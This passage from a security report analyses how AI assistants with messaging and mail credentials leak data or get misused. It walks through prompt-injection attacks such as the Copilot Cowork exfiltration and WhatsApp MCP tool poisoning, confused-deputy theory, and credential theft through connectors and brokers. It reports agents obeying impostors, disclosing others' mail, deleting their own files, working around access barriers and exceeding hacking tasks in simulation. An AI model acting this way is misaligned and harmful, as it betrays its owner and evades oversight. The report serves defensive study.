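The alert can also include a link. Suppose a fake airline email gets the assistant to send "Check-in closes soon" with a link to a fake airline page. The owner might have noticed the sender's odd address in her mail program, but the alert arrives under her own assistant's name. A spam filter may not remove the email before the assistant reads it. When Czybik and colleagues tested their university's commercial filter on their phishing emails, it flagged one of 3,949.

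A message can disclose private information even when it is sent only to someone entitled to read it. An alert about the owner's hospital appointment, for example, passes through the alert company's servers on its way to her phone. The company can read it unless the sending program encrypts the text so that only her phone can read it. If her phone shows alerts while locked, anyone sitting next to it can read the alert too. A list of permitted recipients therefore doesn't cover everyone who receives the data, and the owner also has to consider every company and server that handles the message.

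A message can leak files even when only the agent's user receives it. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an agent that works with a person's mail, files and chats in Microsoft 365, asks for approval before it sends an email or a post in Teams, Microsoft's chat application, but not when the recipient is the user herself. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* describes an attack in which the user adds a file of instructions she found online, where an attacker has planted five lines among 81. When she asks for a recap of her week, the agent follows the planted lines. It collects links that let anyone download her recent files without signing in, and it sends her a Teams message containing images whose addresses include those links. When she opens the message, Teams requests the images from the attacker's server, and the attacker can use the links in those requests to download the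 files.

The attack worked in all five of PromptArmor's trials. The message was short, but each link in it gave access to a whole file, so limiting message length would not have limited the loss. The user could not have caught the attack in Cowork's display, which listed the agent's steps but left out the harmful part of the message. PromptArmor treats the problem as a design risk rather than a single bug. Administrators can block file downloads, but users then can't print or sync those files or open them in Microsoft's desktop applications.

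Willison (2026) pointed out that the leak came from the way the application displayed the messages. A notifier that shows plain text and fetches nothing would not have this problem. An ntfy alert could leak the owner's data if the model can choose its icon's web address and put the data in it.

An assistant can also flood its owner with alerts gradually, without sending many on any one day. Suppose it sends three unnecessary alerts a day and the owner has four real flight changes a year. She then gets more than 270 useless alerts for each useful one. After a few months she may sensibly stop looking at them and miss her 7:15 flight. Pushover's repeating emergency alerts are harder to ignore, which helps in an emergency such as a house fire, but an unnecessary one gives her a strong reason to uninstall the app.

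### What the owner can take back

Some of this harm can be undone. If an agent discloses a password, the owner can make the disclosed copy useless by changing the password, but she can't change a diagnosis. Deleting a post about her oncology appointment prevents more colleagues from reading it, but those who have read it still know. Email is harder to undo because a message to another organisation is stored on a server where the sender has no right to delete anything.

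The time available to delete a message before data leaks depends on how the data leaves. With a link preview, the data may leak a second after the agent posts, before anyone has seen the message. In the Copilot Cowork attack, the files were safe until the user opened the message, so deleting it unopened would have prevented the leak, though few people would know to do that.

A false message does its damage when someone acts on it, so a correction can work if it arrives first. If the assistant wrongly cancels Thursday's meeting on Monday, the owner has three days to correct it. If it sends the accounts department new bank details for a supplier, she may have until the next payment run, and recovering the money after that depends on the banks and whoever received it. The recipient also has to believe the correction. If the owner writes from the same account to say that the last message was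 false, a careful colleague can't tell which message to believe, and the owner may have to telephone.

Stopping a flood of messages is easier, because the owner can switch the agent off or cancel its credential. The charges for texts already sent remain, and the messages stay on other people's phones. She can apologise to the contacts, but she can't undo the effects of an alert that someone missed.

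## How an agent misuses authority it was properly given

A stranger's email can get an AI assistant to post its owner's appointments in the team chat without anyone stealing a credential. Engineers knew about this kind of failure in ordinary software decades before language models had access to email.

### The compiler that overwrote the billing file

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can execute, and could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the programming language and wrote them to a file in its own directory. To allow this, Tymshare gave the compiler a licence to write to any file in that directory.

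The billing records were in the same directory. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had the licence. The debugging output replaced the billing records.

It is hard to say which part was at fault. The customer typed a file name where the compiler accepted one, and the operating system applied its rules correctly. According to Hardy, the code that wrote the debugging output was correct until Tymshare added the licence for an unrelated purpose. The obvious repairs also had problems. If the compiler refused all file names in its own directory, it would block people with a legitimate reason to write there. If it refused only the billing file, the other sensitive files in the directory would still be exposed.

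Hardy's diagnosis is that the compiler had authority from two sources. It was supposed to write debugging output with the customer's authority and statistics with its own licence, but it had no way to tell the operating system which of them it meant to use. He called it a confused deputy. Each part of his story has a counterpart in the running example:

| At Tymshare | In the running example |
|---|---|
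| The compiler | The assistant |
| The licence to write in the compiler's directory | The webhook address and the other stored credentials |
| The customer | A stranger who emails the owner |
| The file name the customer supplied | A request in the email |
| The billing file, which the customer had no right to overwrite | The team channel, where the stranger has no right to post |
| The operating system, which checked the licence | The chat service, which checks the webhook address |

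The assistant is harder to fix than the compiler because an email can influence both which tool the assistant calls and the arguments it passes. The compiler used the customer's text only as a file name, so the customer could only redirect the output.

Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to write to it. A customer gives the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name, and a customer with no right to write to the billing file has no such capability to give. If the assistant worked this way, the stranger's email would carry no authority to post in the team chat, so a post made on the stranger's behalf would fail.

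But this works only if the program can identify whom it is acting for. The compiler's programmers could write one line of code for statistics and another for debugging output, whereas a model's tool call doesn't reliably show whether the owner's instruction or the stranger's email prompted it. A model that has followed a planted instruction could also mislabel the resulting call as requested by the owner.

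### The argument and its premises

The case for worrying about the assistant has three premises:

1. The agent reads text from strangers.
2. No known defence makes a model always ignore instructions in that text.
3. The agent can use its sending authority while it reads.

If all three are true, a stranger may be able to send messages with the owner's authority. The attempt may fail, and even a successful one can do only what the credential permits.

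Willison (2025), in *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems*, made a similar argument soon after connectors became popular, describing language models as extremely vulnerable to confused deputy attacks because they trust any text that sounds convincing. The second premise has since become much more contested than the other two.

### Keeping strangers' text out

An owner could try to keep strangers' text away from the assistant by letting it read mail only from people she knows. This would stop a prankster who writes about a flight. However, people she knows also forward and quote what strangers have written, and an attacker who has taken over a colleague's account can write from that address. The filter would also block useful mail. If she had never dealt with her airline before, the assistant would miss the message about her 7:15 departure.

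An agent that reads only a freezer's temperature and sends an alert when it rises receives no outside text that it could follow as instructions. But most people who want an assistant for their mail want it to read what other people have written, and that text can contain instructions.

Outside text can also reach an agent through a connector. In *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025), the security company Invariant Labs linked an AI application to two connectors. One was a genuine WhatsApp connector, which let the agent read and send messages from the user's account. The other belonged to the attacker and offered a tool that returned a fact of the day. The tool's description was harmless when the user approved it, but the second time the connector started, it supplied a different description that contained instructions about sending WhatsApp messages. The application did not notify the user of the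 change.

The model's input included the descriptions of all available tools, so the model received these instructions even though nobody had used the attacker's tool. When the agent next sent a WhatsApp message, the model replaced the recipient with the attacker's number and added the chat history it had already retrieved. The history was therefore sent as an ordinary message from the user's account. WhatsApp's encryption didn't help, because it protects a message on the way to its recipient, and here the recipient was the attacker. Isolating the attacker's connector from the rest of the computer wouldn't have helped either, because its code didn't need access to WhatsApp.

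The application asked the user to approve the message, but the approval box showed a phone number instead of a contact's name, and the stolen text was outside the visible part of the box.

Two days later, Invariant Labs added a version of the attack that didn't need a hostile connector. The attacker only had to know the user's number and send a WhatsApp message containing instructions. When the agent listed recent chats, the model read the message and leaked the user's contacts to the attacker. This version was harder to get working. Invariant Labs suggests that models may give less weight to what a tool returns than to the tool's description, perhaps because of how developers train them.

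Invariant Labs showed that the attack was possible but did not measure how often it worked, and models have improved since April 2025. The changing tool description is also fairly easy to deal with, because the runtime can warn the user whenever it differs from the one she approved. The incoming message is a more lasting problem. As Willison pointed out, it doesn't depend on MCP and can arise wherever a model with tools reads text written by others.

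### How often planted instructions still work

The best objection to the second premise is that it describes older models. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, failed in all 129 of the company's test scenarios for browser agents. If models now ignore planted instructions this reliably, an owner might reasonably worry about other risks instead.

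AgentDojo, a benchmark from 2024, puts a model in simulated workplaces, including a Slack workspace. The model works on a user's task while reading data that contains an attacker's instruction. The benchmark records how often the model completes the user's task and how often it completes the attacker's. Researchers still use it to compare defences. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses it to test its own defence.

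AI developers have moved to harder tests as their models have neared perfect scores on earlier ones. OpenAI retired its own tests of attacks through connectors and function calls for this reason, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Anthropic did the same with a benchmark called Agent Red Teaming, according to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site. Both companies now report results on attacks collected by the security firm Gray Swan. The version Anthropic used has 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, which cover coding, tool use and operating a computer through its screen.

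On that version, a single attack on Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. For comparison, Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes 15-attempt success rates of 5.5% for Opus 4.8 (Anthropic's previous model in the series), 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. An owner's exposure therefore depends heavily on which model her assistant runs on.

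OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and tested it on a different selection of 1,810 Gray Swan attacks. With Astra's safeguards on and 15 attempts allowed, the success rate was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for Sol. This set may have been harder, since Sol's rate on the other set was only 20.0%, so the figures don't show that Astra is four times as easy to mislead as Opus 5.

OpenAI's internal results look better. Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks, which are planted in material the model reads, compared with 96.23% for Sol. But these attacks came from GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI also uses to train its models. A model may do better against an attacker it has trained against than against a person who tries something new, which is a reason to give the Gray Swan results more weight.

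Prompt injection can become much more likely to succeed when the attacker tries repeatedly. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates for an earlier Anthropic model of 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If each attempt had independently had a 4.7% chance of success, a hundred attempts would have succeeded about 99% of the time. The lower reported figure suggests that repeated attempts help the attacker in some situations, but that in others the model resists however many are made.

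Attack success also depends on the setting. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment with no added safeguards. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. After 200 attempts, the rate was 78.6% without added safeguards and 57.1% with them. VentureBeat also reports that an attacker that adapted to the behaviour of Opus 4.8 in a coding environment succeeded on 7.03% of single attempts, and that safeguards cut this to 2.09%. None of these settings is quite the same as an assistant reading mail and sending alerts.

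These results support a weaker version of the objection, that a casual attacker who sends one email to an assistant running on the best current model will very probably fail. But the premise concerns a defence that always works, and one that rarely fails does not meet that standard. Even the perfect browser result leaves some doubt. If the 129 scenarios were a random sample of those an agent might meet, zero successful attacks would still be compatible with a weakness in about one scenario in 43.

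An attacker can also target many owners at once. A stranger could send the same email to 10,000 assistants, and at a success rate of 0.2%, about 20 would comply. That number is only illustrative, because Gray Swan selected its attacks for the test, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* makes the general point that such percentages are not the probability of a breach in real use. A real attacker also usually can't see why an email failed, which makes it harder to improve the next one.

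Training alone may also not bring the rate to zero, because nothing in the model's input marks the owner's words in a way that a stranger can't imitate. According to The Decoder, OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Ji and colleagues cite research in which attackers also fooled a second model added to detect attacks, and they favour fixed rules outside the model. Such rules can block the resulting tool call, but they don't stop the model from following a planted instruction.

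### Reading and sending at the same time

A careful design never gives the model the credential, which protects well against theft but doesn't prevent misuse. Tymshare's customer never had the compiler's licence and only needed the compiler to use it. Similarly, a stranger who gets the model to emit a tool call doesn't need to know the webhook address.

A better objection is that the assistant can be built differently. Some designs separate the part that reads strangers' text from the part that can send messages. Even without that separation, the runtime could offer the model only the phone-alert tool when it checks mail for flight changes. The third premise would then be false for the team chat, because the model would have no tool for posting there while it reads the airline's email.

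When an owner wants her assistant to read emails about her flight and alert her phone, the content of the email has to influence the content of the alert. A developer can narrow that influence, for example by letting through only a flight number and a time, but a false time would still get her up too early.

### Who may instruct the agent

The owner often wants the assistant to do what other people ask in messages, although this report has so far treated instructions from anyone but the owner as attacks. If a colleague asks to move a call to four o'clock, the assistant should move it, but it should refuse if the same colleague asks for a list of everyone who has emailed the owner this week. The assistant needs to establish who sent a message and what that person is allowed to request.

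In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues examined what happens when agents misuse authority they were given. In February 2026 the team gave OpenClaw agents their own email accounts and access to Discord, a group chat service. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make the agents misbehave. Each agent had an owner, and most of the people who wrote to it had no authority over it.

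One researcher used only social pressure, which can also work on help desk staff, to get an agent called Ash to disclose emails that had nothing to do with him. He told Ash that an email he had sent it was lost, rejected the fixes it suggested, accused it of violating his privacy and said that time was running out. He then asked for a list of all emails since the previous day, supposedly to find the problem faster. Ash gave him 124 records with senders and subjects, most of them unrelated to him. When he asked for the contents, it gave him the text of nine unrelated emails.

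Another agent, Jarvis, managed a mailbox in which the researchers had planted a Social Security number, bank details and medical information. It refused a direct request for the number. When a researcher without authority asked it to forward the whole email, Jarvis disclosed everything, including the number. It had apparently refused the first request because of the sensitive words in it. If it had checked whether this person was entitled to read the owner's mail, it would have refused both requests.

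An agent that identifies its owner by display name can obey an impostor. A researcher changed his Discord display name to match that of Ash's owner and asked for privileged actions. In their existing channel, Ash refused because the account's permanent user ID was still the researcher's. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name. Ash had no record there of the earlier conversation and accepted him as its owner. On his instructions, it deleted the files that held its memory and settings, changed its own name and gave him administrative access.

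In a later test, another researcher impersonated the owner in the same way and told Ash an invented story about an emergency, which defamed a named person. Ash emailed the warning to its entire contact list. Within minutes, recipients were writing to ask about it.

Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's permanent user ID in the agent's instructions so that the agent can recognise the owner in every channel. It would be safer still for the runtime to compare the ID using a few lines of ordinary code, which a persuasive message can't influence. Identifying the owner is harder when an agent receives messages through several services, because the owner has a different ID on each and some services offer weaker proof of identity than others.

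Even a correct ID identifies only an account, which someone else may be using. In one test, a researcher emailed two agents, claimed to be their owner, and said that an impostor had taken over the owner's Discord account. Both agents rejected this false claim, but they confirmed their judgement by asking the Discord account whether it still belonged to the owner. If the claim had been true, the impostor would have said yes. The agents had no independent way to check, such as a phone call to someone who knew the owner.

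Verifying who sent a message also doesn't establish who wrote the text in it. The owner may paste a stranger's invitation into a message and ask the agent to deal with it. The message is really from her, but the stranger wrote part of it.

In the running example, colleagues can instruct the assistant by email but not through the team chat, because its webhook can only post messages there. The owner might replace the webhook with a bot token that has reading scopes, just so the assistant can answer questions about her availability. Everyone in the channel would then have a second way to instruct it.

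*Agents of Chaos* shows that these failures can happen, but not how often they do. Shapira and colleagues set out to find failures, not estimate rates, and they did not record every attack that failed. They also let untrusted people write to the agents directly, which OpenClaw's security guidance advises against. The agents had unrestricted access to their machines, well beyond the default. Ash and Jarvis both ran on Kimi K2.5, an openly available model, so the email disclosures and the successful impersonation don't show how a stronger model would have behaved. However, two agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 carried out most of the file and data requests they received from people who weren't their owner.

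The agents also resisted some attacks. One rejected more than a dozen attempts to override its restrictions with fake system commands and similar tricks, and it ignored instructions hidden in an image. Ash refused to forge an email from someone else's address, even after the researcher insisted it was a harmless exercise. The agents seem to have been better at recognising requests that looked like attacks than at refusing ordinary requests from the wrong person.

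### Overreach with no attacker

Ji and colleagues define privilege escalation by an agent as any action beyond the minimum needed to fulfil the user's request. If the owner asks for an alert when her flight changes, the agent needs only to read the airline's email and send her one alert. Posting the new time in the team chat would be privilege escalation. So would sending the right alert to the wrong phone, because the definition covers a tool call's arguments as well as the choice of tool.

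This definition doesn't involve an attacker. To keep their problem manageable, Ji and colleagues assume that agents exceed their task only when someone provokes them. That assumption doesn't always hold in real use. Boyd's OpenClaw agent, which sent more than 500 unwanted messages, may be a counterexample, although the cause is unclear.

In one case described in *Agents of Chaos*, an owner told an agent to check its email and respond when appropriate. The agent kept replying to emails it had already answered because nobody had told it when to stop. After several days of adjustments, the owner restricted it to unread mail. In another case, an agent named Ash said it would reply "silently via email only" while it was posting about the matter in a public Discord channel. Nobody had tricked it into doing so. The paper attributes this kind of mistake to agents' poor grasp of who can see which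 channel.

The minimum is also hard to determine in advance. "Sort out the scheduling emails" might require one reply or fifteen, and even the owner may not know until she has seen them. A runtime can't check each tool call against a list of necessary actions, because most requests have no such list.

OpenAI measured overreach in simulated workplaces with email, messaging and sales software. The tasks had ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions, but each could be completed safely. OpenAI ran the tests with and without a confirmation policy (instructions on when to get the user's approval, for example before sending certain messages). The table gives the share of runs with each unintended outcome.

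| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unintended outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised external communication | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Disclosure of data | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

OpenAI designed these tasks to cause mistakes, so the rates in everyday use are probably lower. Astra, the newer model, made far fewer mistakes than Sol. The confirmation policy helped Sol considerably but did little for Astra, which disclosed data about as often with the policy as without it. An instruction to ask first can't help when the model doesn't recognise that the information it is about to send is private.

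A good result on one test of overreach may not carry over to another. OpenAI built a test in which a model faces a very difficult or impossible hacking task and could cheat by attacking something outside its target. Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond the target 48% of the time, while Astra never did. But Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* cites independent tests in which Astra did exceed its task, creating fake identities and trying to attack the people who maintain widely used software, all in simulation. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, reported similar behaviour in a simulated environment with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. Hacking tasks are very different from handling flight alerts, so these tests are weak evidence of how often an office assistant would overreach,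 but they do show that a model can go beyond its task without any planted instruction.

Another OpenAI test is closer to the assistant's situation. It placed models in simulated workplaces, starting just after the model had met a barrier, such as an error message denying access. The right response was to respect the barrier. Without system-level safeguards and at the highest reasoning setting, Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Most of the situations were low-stakes, and people often want an assistant to be persistent. But if the team chat rejects a post, a persistent assistant whose mail credential allows sending may email the same text to the whole team.

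## Theft of the credential, and keeping it away from the model

Someone who has copied the assistant's webhook address can send messages from their own computer, so the owner can't stop them by switching the assistant off. Switching it off does stop the damage when a stranger's email has misled the assistant.

A thief who uses the credential also bypasses the runtime and every check in it, so they can send messages from any country, while the owner is asleep, and as fast as the messaging service allows.

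A thief can also use everything the credential permits, including functions that the assistant's tools leave out. Suppose the mail connector lets the model search only the past seven days of mail, but its token covers the whole mailbox. A thief who copies the token can read mail from years ago.

In one respect, though, a thief can do less than someone who misleads the agent. The assistant can read the owner's calendar and post in the team chat. A thief with only the webhook address can post there but has no appointments to disclose. A stolen webhook is therefore mainly useful for deception and flooding, while a stolen mail token is mainly useful for disclosure.

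### How copies of a credential accumulate

*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) traces how a credential spreads once the model can read it. If the owner pastes her webhook address into a conversation with the assistant and writes "post it here", the address enters the conversation history, and the software may copy it into logs, the agent's long-term memory, code the model writes and error messages. Most of these systems are designed to keep information and make it easy to find, which is the wrong way to treat a secret. If the owner deletes her original message, the other copies remain.

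Agents sometimes make credentials easier to steal. In *Phishing the agent*, Kirk and Daly (2026) asked OpenClaw to set up a recurring task on the social network X, and it requested the account's login details in a Telegram chat. Telegram doesn't encrypt chats with bots end to end, so the company and anyone else with access to the chat could read anything the user typed there. For services without OAuth, OpenClaw can keep secrets in an unencrypted configuration file that the agent can open. Keeping a key out of the prompt is therefore not enough, because a model that can read files can bring the key into its own input at any time.

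Kirk and Daly work for Okta, which sells software for managing logins and permissions, including those of agents. In one test, they assumed that an attacker had taken over the Telegram account through which a user controlled her OpenClaw agent. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and had full access to her computer, including where macOS stores passwords. The attacker obtained an OAuth token in the Telegram chat. In another test, an agent handed over the refresh token for a test Gmail account, then correctly warned that the token was now exposed and needed replacing.

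A model may even disclose credentials that nobody asked for. Kirk and Daly told an agent to fill in an inquiry form on a mock website for a pie business, and it entered all its stored credentials in the box for an email address. That agent ran on a small model made without the usual safety restrictions, a kind few owners would choose. Agents running on Claude often noticed suspicious requests and refused them. The tests show that a model can leak secrets it can access, but they were not designed to measure how often.

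A real attacker used the same route in March 2026. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that one of its researchers was running agents on a personal rented server behind a login page. The control software, which the researcher had built largely with AI, had a flaw that silently turned off the login. The attacker found the server, asked an agent for its API key and got it. The key was for paid use of AI models and could not be used to send messages, but an agent with a webhook address in its input could reveal the address in the same way.

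### Settings, databases and connectors

Thieves often don't need the model's help to steal a credential. In January 2026, for example, Jamieson O'Reilly used search engines for internet-connected machines to find open OpenClaw control panels, and he warned about them. *Agents run amok* (Kirk, 2026) attributes the exposure to misconfigured proxy servers, which pass web traffic to the panels. The settings in these panels included API keys, bot tokens, OAuth tokens and signing keys. An intruder could also read full conversation histories, private messages and attached files.

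Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened the same month, gave each agent an API key for posting and kept the keys in a central database. Its developer, who said AI had written all of the site's code, left a database key in the code that every visitor's browser downloads. Anyone who looked at that code could open the database without logging in, take an agent's key and post under its name. The database also contained owners' email addresses and private messages. According to Kirk, Moltbook listed more than 1.6 million agents a few days later, though some were spam bots. Owners could not have prevented this leak by protecting their own computers, because the service had its own copy of every key.

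Connectors also expose credentials, since they need them to work. Postmark, a service that delivers email for other programs, maintains an official MCP server. Another developer copied that server's code and published it as postmark-mcp on npm, a public collection of software packages. The security company Koi found that the first 15 versions worked properly. Version 1.0.16 added a single line that sent a blind copy of every outgoing email to an address the developer controlled.

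People were downloading the package about 1,500 times a week. Koi guesses that about 300 organisations were affected, assuming a fifth of one week's downloads were in active use. When Koi contacted the developer, he did not reply and deleted the package from npm, but this did not remove it from computers that already had it.

Nobody had to copy a credential in this case. Replacing the credential would not have helped, because the owner would have given the new one to the same connector. The model could not have detected the problem, because it asked the tool to send an email and received confirmation that the email was sent. A credential that permits only sending would not have protected the messages, since the developer could read each one as it went out.

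A connector can also let others use its authority without being malicious itself. OSV's *CVE-2026-46555* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes a third-party WhatsApp connector that accepted commands from other programs on the same computer without checking where they came from. Any program running under the user's account, such as another connector or a code editor add-on, could send WhatsApp messages in her name and attach any file she could open, including private keys and saved browser sessions. A web page she visited could do the same through her browser.

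Version 0.2.1 requires a token from every program that calls the connector and confines attachments to one folder. OSV rates the flaw's severity 7.7 out of 10 and lists no attack that used it. A program exploiting the flaw would have needed no WhatsApp credential of its own, only a way to reach the connector, which was itself a confused deputy.

### How a credential broker works

A credential broker is a trusted component that adds the credential to an outgoing request, so that the model never sees it. Kenney and colleagues describe one such design, and Naik (2026), in *How developers secure AI agent access to APIs*, describes another. Both work for companies that sell a broker. If the assistant's owner used one for her team chat, a post would go through these steps:

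1. The model emits a tool call that names a connection, such as "team chat", and supplies the text. The name is only a label, and a thief who copied it could not use it to contact the chat service.
2. The broker looks up the label in its own records to find the credential and the service that may receive it.
3. The broker, or a policy check in front of it, decides whether to allow this call with these arguments. Naik recommends doing this before loading the credential.
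4. The broker confirms that the request is going to the permitted service, adds the credential and sends the request. If an access token has expired, the broker gets a new one first.
5. The broker returns the service's answer to the runtime without the credential.

Without the destination check, a planted instruction could get the agent to address a request to the attacker's server, and the broker would attach the credential and send the request.

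Brokers and ordinary connectors both add the credential after the model has chosen what to send, but a broker also stores it somewhere separate that neither the model nor any code it runs can read. An OpenClaw agent that can open its own configuration file doesn't have this separation, even if nobody pastes a key into the chat. The separation also has to withstand an intruder on the agent's machine. METR's attacker set up lasting access to the researcher's server, so a broker storing its keys on that server might not have protected them.

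### Testing a broker

Kenney and colleagues at Corvic AI tested their own company's product, Corvic Security Vault, on 27 September 2026. They ran code in Corvic's isolated environment for agents and gave it one connection at a time, first to an economic database and then to GitHub. They made 16 probes, mostly attempts to find the credential or get it sent to the wrong place, and wrote down the secure outcome for each in advance.

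One probe checked that the broker worked, because an environment with no network connection would also leak nothing. The code sent GitHub a request without a credential, and GitHub responded as it would to a logged-in user, so the broker must have added the credential after the request left the code.

The other probes looked for leaked credentials. The code searched its environment settings, 12 file locations where programs often keep credentials, and its own copy of the GitHub request. It sent requests to three websites that send back whatever they receive, and no credential appeared in their replies. It also called OpenAI's API with the GitHub connection attached, and OpenAI rejected the request because it contained no credential. It then tried to reach the internal addresses where cloud providers issue credentials to their customers' machines, and both attempts timed out. All 16 probes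 had the expected secure outcome.

The connection to the economic database did not work, however. The database, run by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, expects the key in the web address, but the stored connection put it in a header, a labelled field sent with a request. Kenney and colleagues count this failure separately from the security results because the credential did not leak.

The assistant's owner could run into the same mismatch. Her Slack webhook has its secret in the URL, and Pushover expects its token in a message field. A broker that can add credentials only as headers would work with neither, and if she were in a hurry, she might go back to pasting both credentials into a settings file.

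The experiments are reasonable evidence that this broker works as designed in ordinary use, but much weaker evidence that it would withstand a determined attacker. The researchers did not repeat the trials to see whether the results varied, and they looked for credentials in familiar formats, so they could have missed one in an unfamiliar format. They did not test what happens when a permitted service redirects a request elsewhere or when an attacker controls that service. They also did not verify how the vault encrypts stored secrets.

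Kenney and colleagues also judged how much a broker reduces eight threats. They rated the likelihood and impact of each from 1 to 5 and multiplied the two ratings. Five of the results are:

| Threat | Score without a broker | Score with a broker |
|---|---|---|
| Secret pasted into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| Credential found in the agent's environment | 20 | 4 |
| Long-lived token used elsewhere by a thief | 20 | 8 |
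| Prompt injection through outside material | 25 | 12 |
| Connection with excessive permissions | 20 | 15 |

These numbers are experts' opinions of their own kind of product and only rank the threats. The drop from 25 to 12 for prompt injection looks too large, because a broker prevents a planted instruction from extracting the credential but doesn't make the model any less likely to follow the instruction.

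Excessive permissions are almost as risky with a broker as without one, because a broker doesn't change what a token permits. If the assistant's mail connection has the gmail.modify permission and a stranger's email gets the model to write to the accounts department, the broker adds the token as usual, without the model ever seeing it, and Google sends the email in the owner's name.

### When thieves attack the broker

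A broker also collects many credentials in one place. Composio connects agents to outside services and stores the credentials that its customers' users have approved. On 21 May 2026 it disclosed a break-in. By its own account (Composio, 2026), the attacker first got into an internal AI tool that monitored connectors for failures, and from there reached the automated system that repairs them. The attacker then registered malicious tool definitions and ran their own code in the environment where Composio executes tool calls.

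The attacker obtained credentials for 5,001 GitHub connections, 12 Gmail connections and a handful of others, including one each for Slack and Google Calendar. These made up about 0.3% of Composio's active connections. A separate temporary store, which the attacker "likely had access to", held another 5,241 API keys. Composio could cancel most of the OAuth tokens itself, but users had to cancel most of the API keys through each service.

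Many of those users may never have heard of Composio. Mintlify, one of its customers, warned that the attacker might have accessed credentials people had given Mintlify's Slack agent. Hyperagent, another customer, reported in *Composio Security Incident* (2026) that the breach had affected the GitHub tokens of a small number of its users.

Other services that hold customers' credentials have had similar losses. In June 2026, according to Klue's *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary*, an intruder used a stolen GitHub token to add code to Klue's integration service to collect Salesforce access and refresh tokens. Naik describes an earlier case in which thieves used tokens taken from the chat product Salesloft Drift to export data from more than 700 organisations, then searched the data for more credentials.

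Composio found that the attacker had also used some employees' Gmail tokens to intercept sign-in links and enter internal systems. A thief could use the assistant's mail token in the same way, even if it permits only reading, because many websites let people sign in or reset a password through a link sent by email. This read-only token may therefore be the most dangerous of the assistant's three credentials to lose.

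An owner could avoid this concentration by running a broker on her own machine, where a break-in would expose only her credentials. She would have to maintain and monitor it herself. For a company with hundreds of connections, a well-run hosted broker is probably still safer than keys scattered through settings files, but the company should expect the broker to attract attackers.

### Expiry against the speed of a theft

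Kirk recommends that agents receive short-lived tokens from an intermediary instead of storing long-lived keys. A token that expires after an hour is useless to anyone who finds it in a log the next day. A thief who uses it immediately has at most an hour, though that may be long enough for the attack.

Attackers can now exploit an exposed credential within minutes. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (November 2026) describes AI agents that search GitHub for OAuth application secrets, which programs use to sign in under their own identity. In one case, an agent found such a secret in public code and signed in with it. Five minutes after starting its search, the agent was taking data from Azure Key Vault, a Microsoft service where companies store other secrets.

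Some of the detail comes from Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets*, an article sponsored by GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked credentials. After a batch of the agent's requests failed because they used the wrong version of the service's API, the agent succeeded with the right version about 28 seconds later. The article says the agent ran on ARTEX, an open-source tool for testing security by attacking systems. Cybersecurity360's *Artex* disagrees, noting that Microsoft did not link this case to ARTEX by name. Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) notes that the five-minute figure comes from one observed case and is not an average.

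Access tokens that lasted only an hour would not have prevented this theft, because five minutes is well within that limit. The agent also had the application's secret, so it could obtain new tokens for as long as the secret remained valid. The assistant's owner has the same weakness if her mail tokens expire hourly but the same file also contains a refresh token and any application secret needed to use it.

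Even five minutes is long enough for a thief with the webhook address to post about 300 messages, and one message is enough to deliver a false instruction to pay a supplier's new bank account.

The theft from METR lasted much longer. The attacker used the stolen key for three weeks and consumed about $600,000 worth of credits, which the model's developer had given METR for free. METR's large experiments routinely produced heavy usage and strange errors, so the extra traffic did not stand out. METR also received no bill that might have drawn attention to the theft, and it could not set a spending limit on the key.

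If METR's key had expired daily, the stolen copy would have stopped working within a day. The thief might have used their lasting access to the server to steal each new key, but that would have taken about twenty visits, each with a chance of detection. METR has since shortened the lifetime of its credentials and begun monitoring its keys for unusual use.

Short credential lifetimes help most with leaks that nobody notices. GitGuardian retested secrets that it had found to be valid in 2022, and more than 64% of them still worked in January 2026. If those secrets had expired after a month, all of them would have stopped working without anybody finding the leaks. Deleting a key from a program's current code doesn't remove it from the code's history, which anyone with a copy can search. GitGuardian also gave an attack agent a simulated repository with nine planted credentials. In every run where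 the agent investigated, it found eight of them, including one that the developer had supposedly removed in the next change. The model then declined to use them, so the test measured only discovery.

### Tokens that work only with a private key

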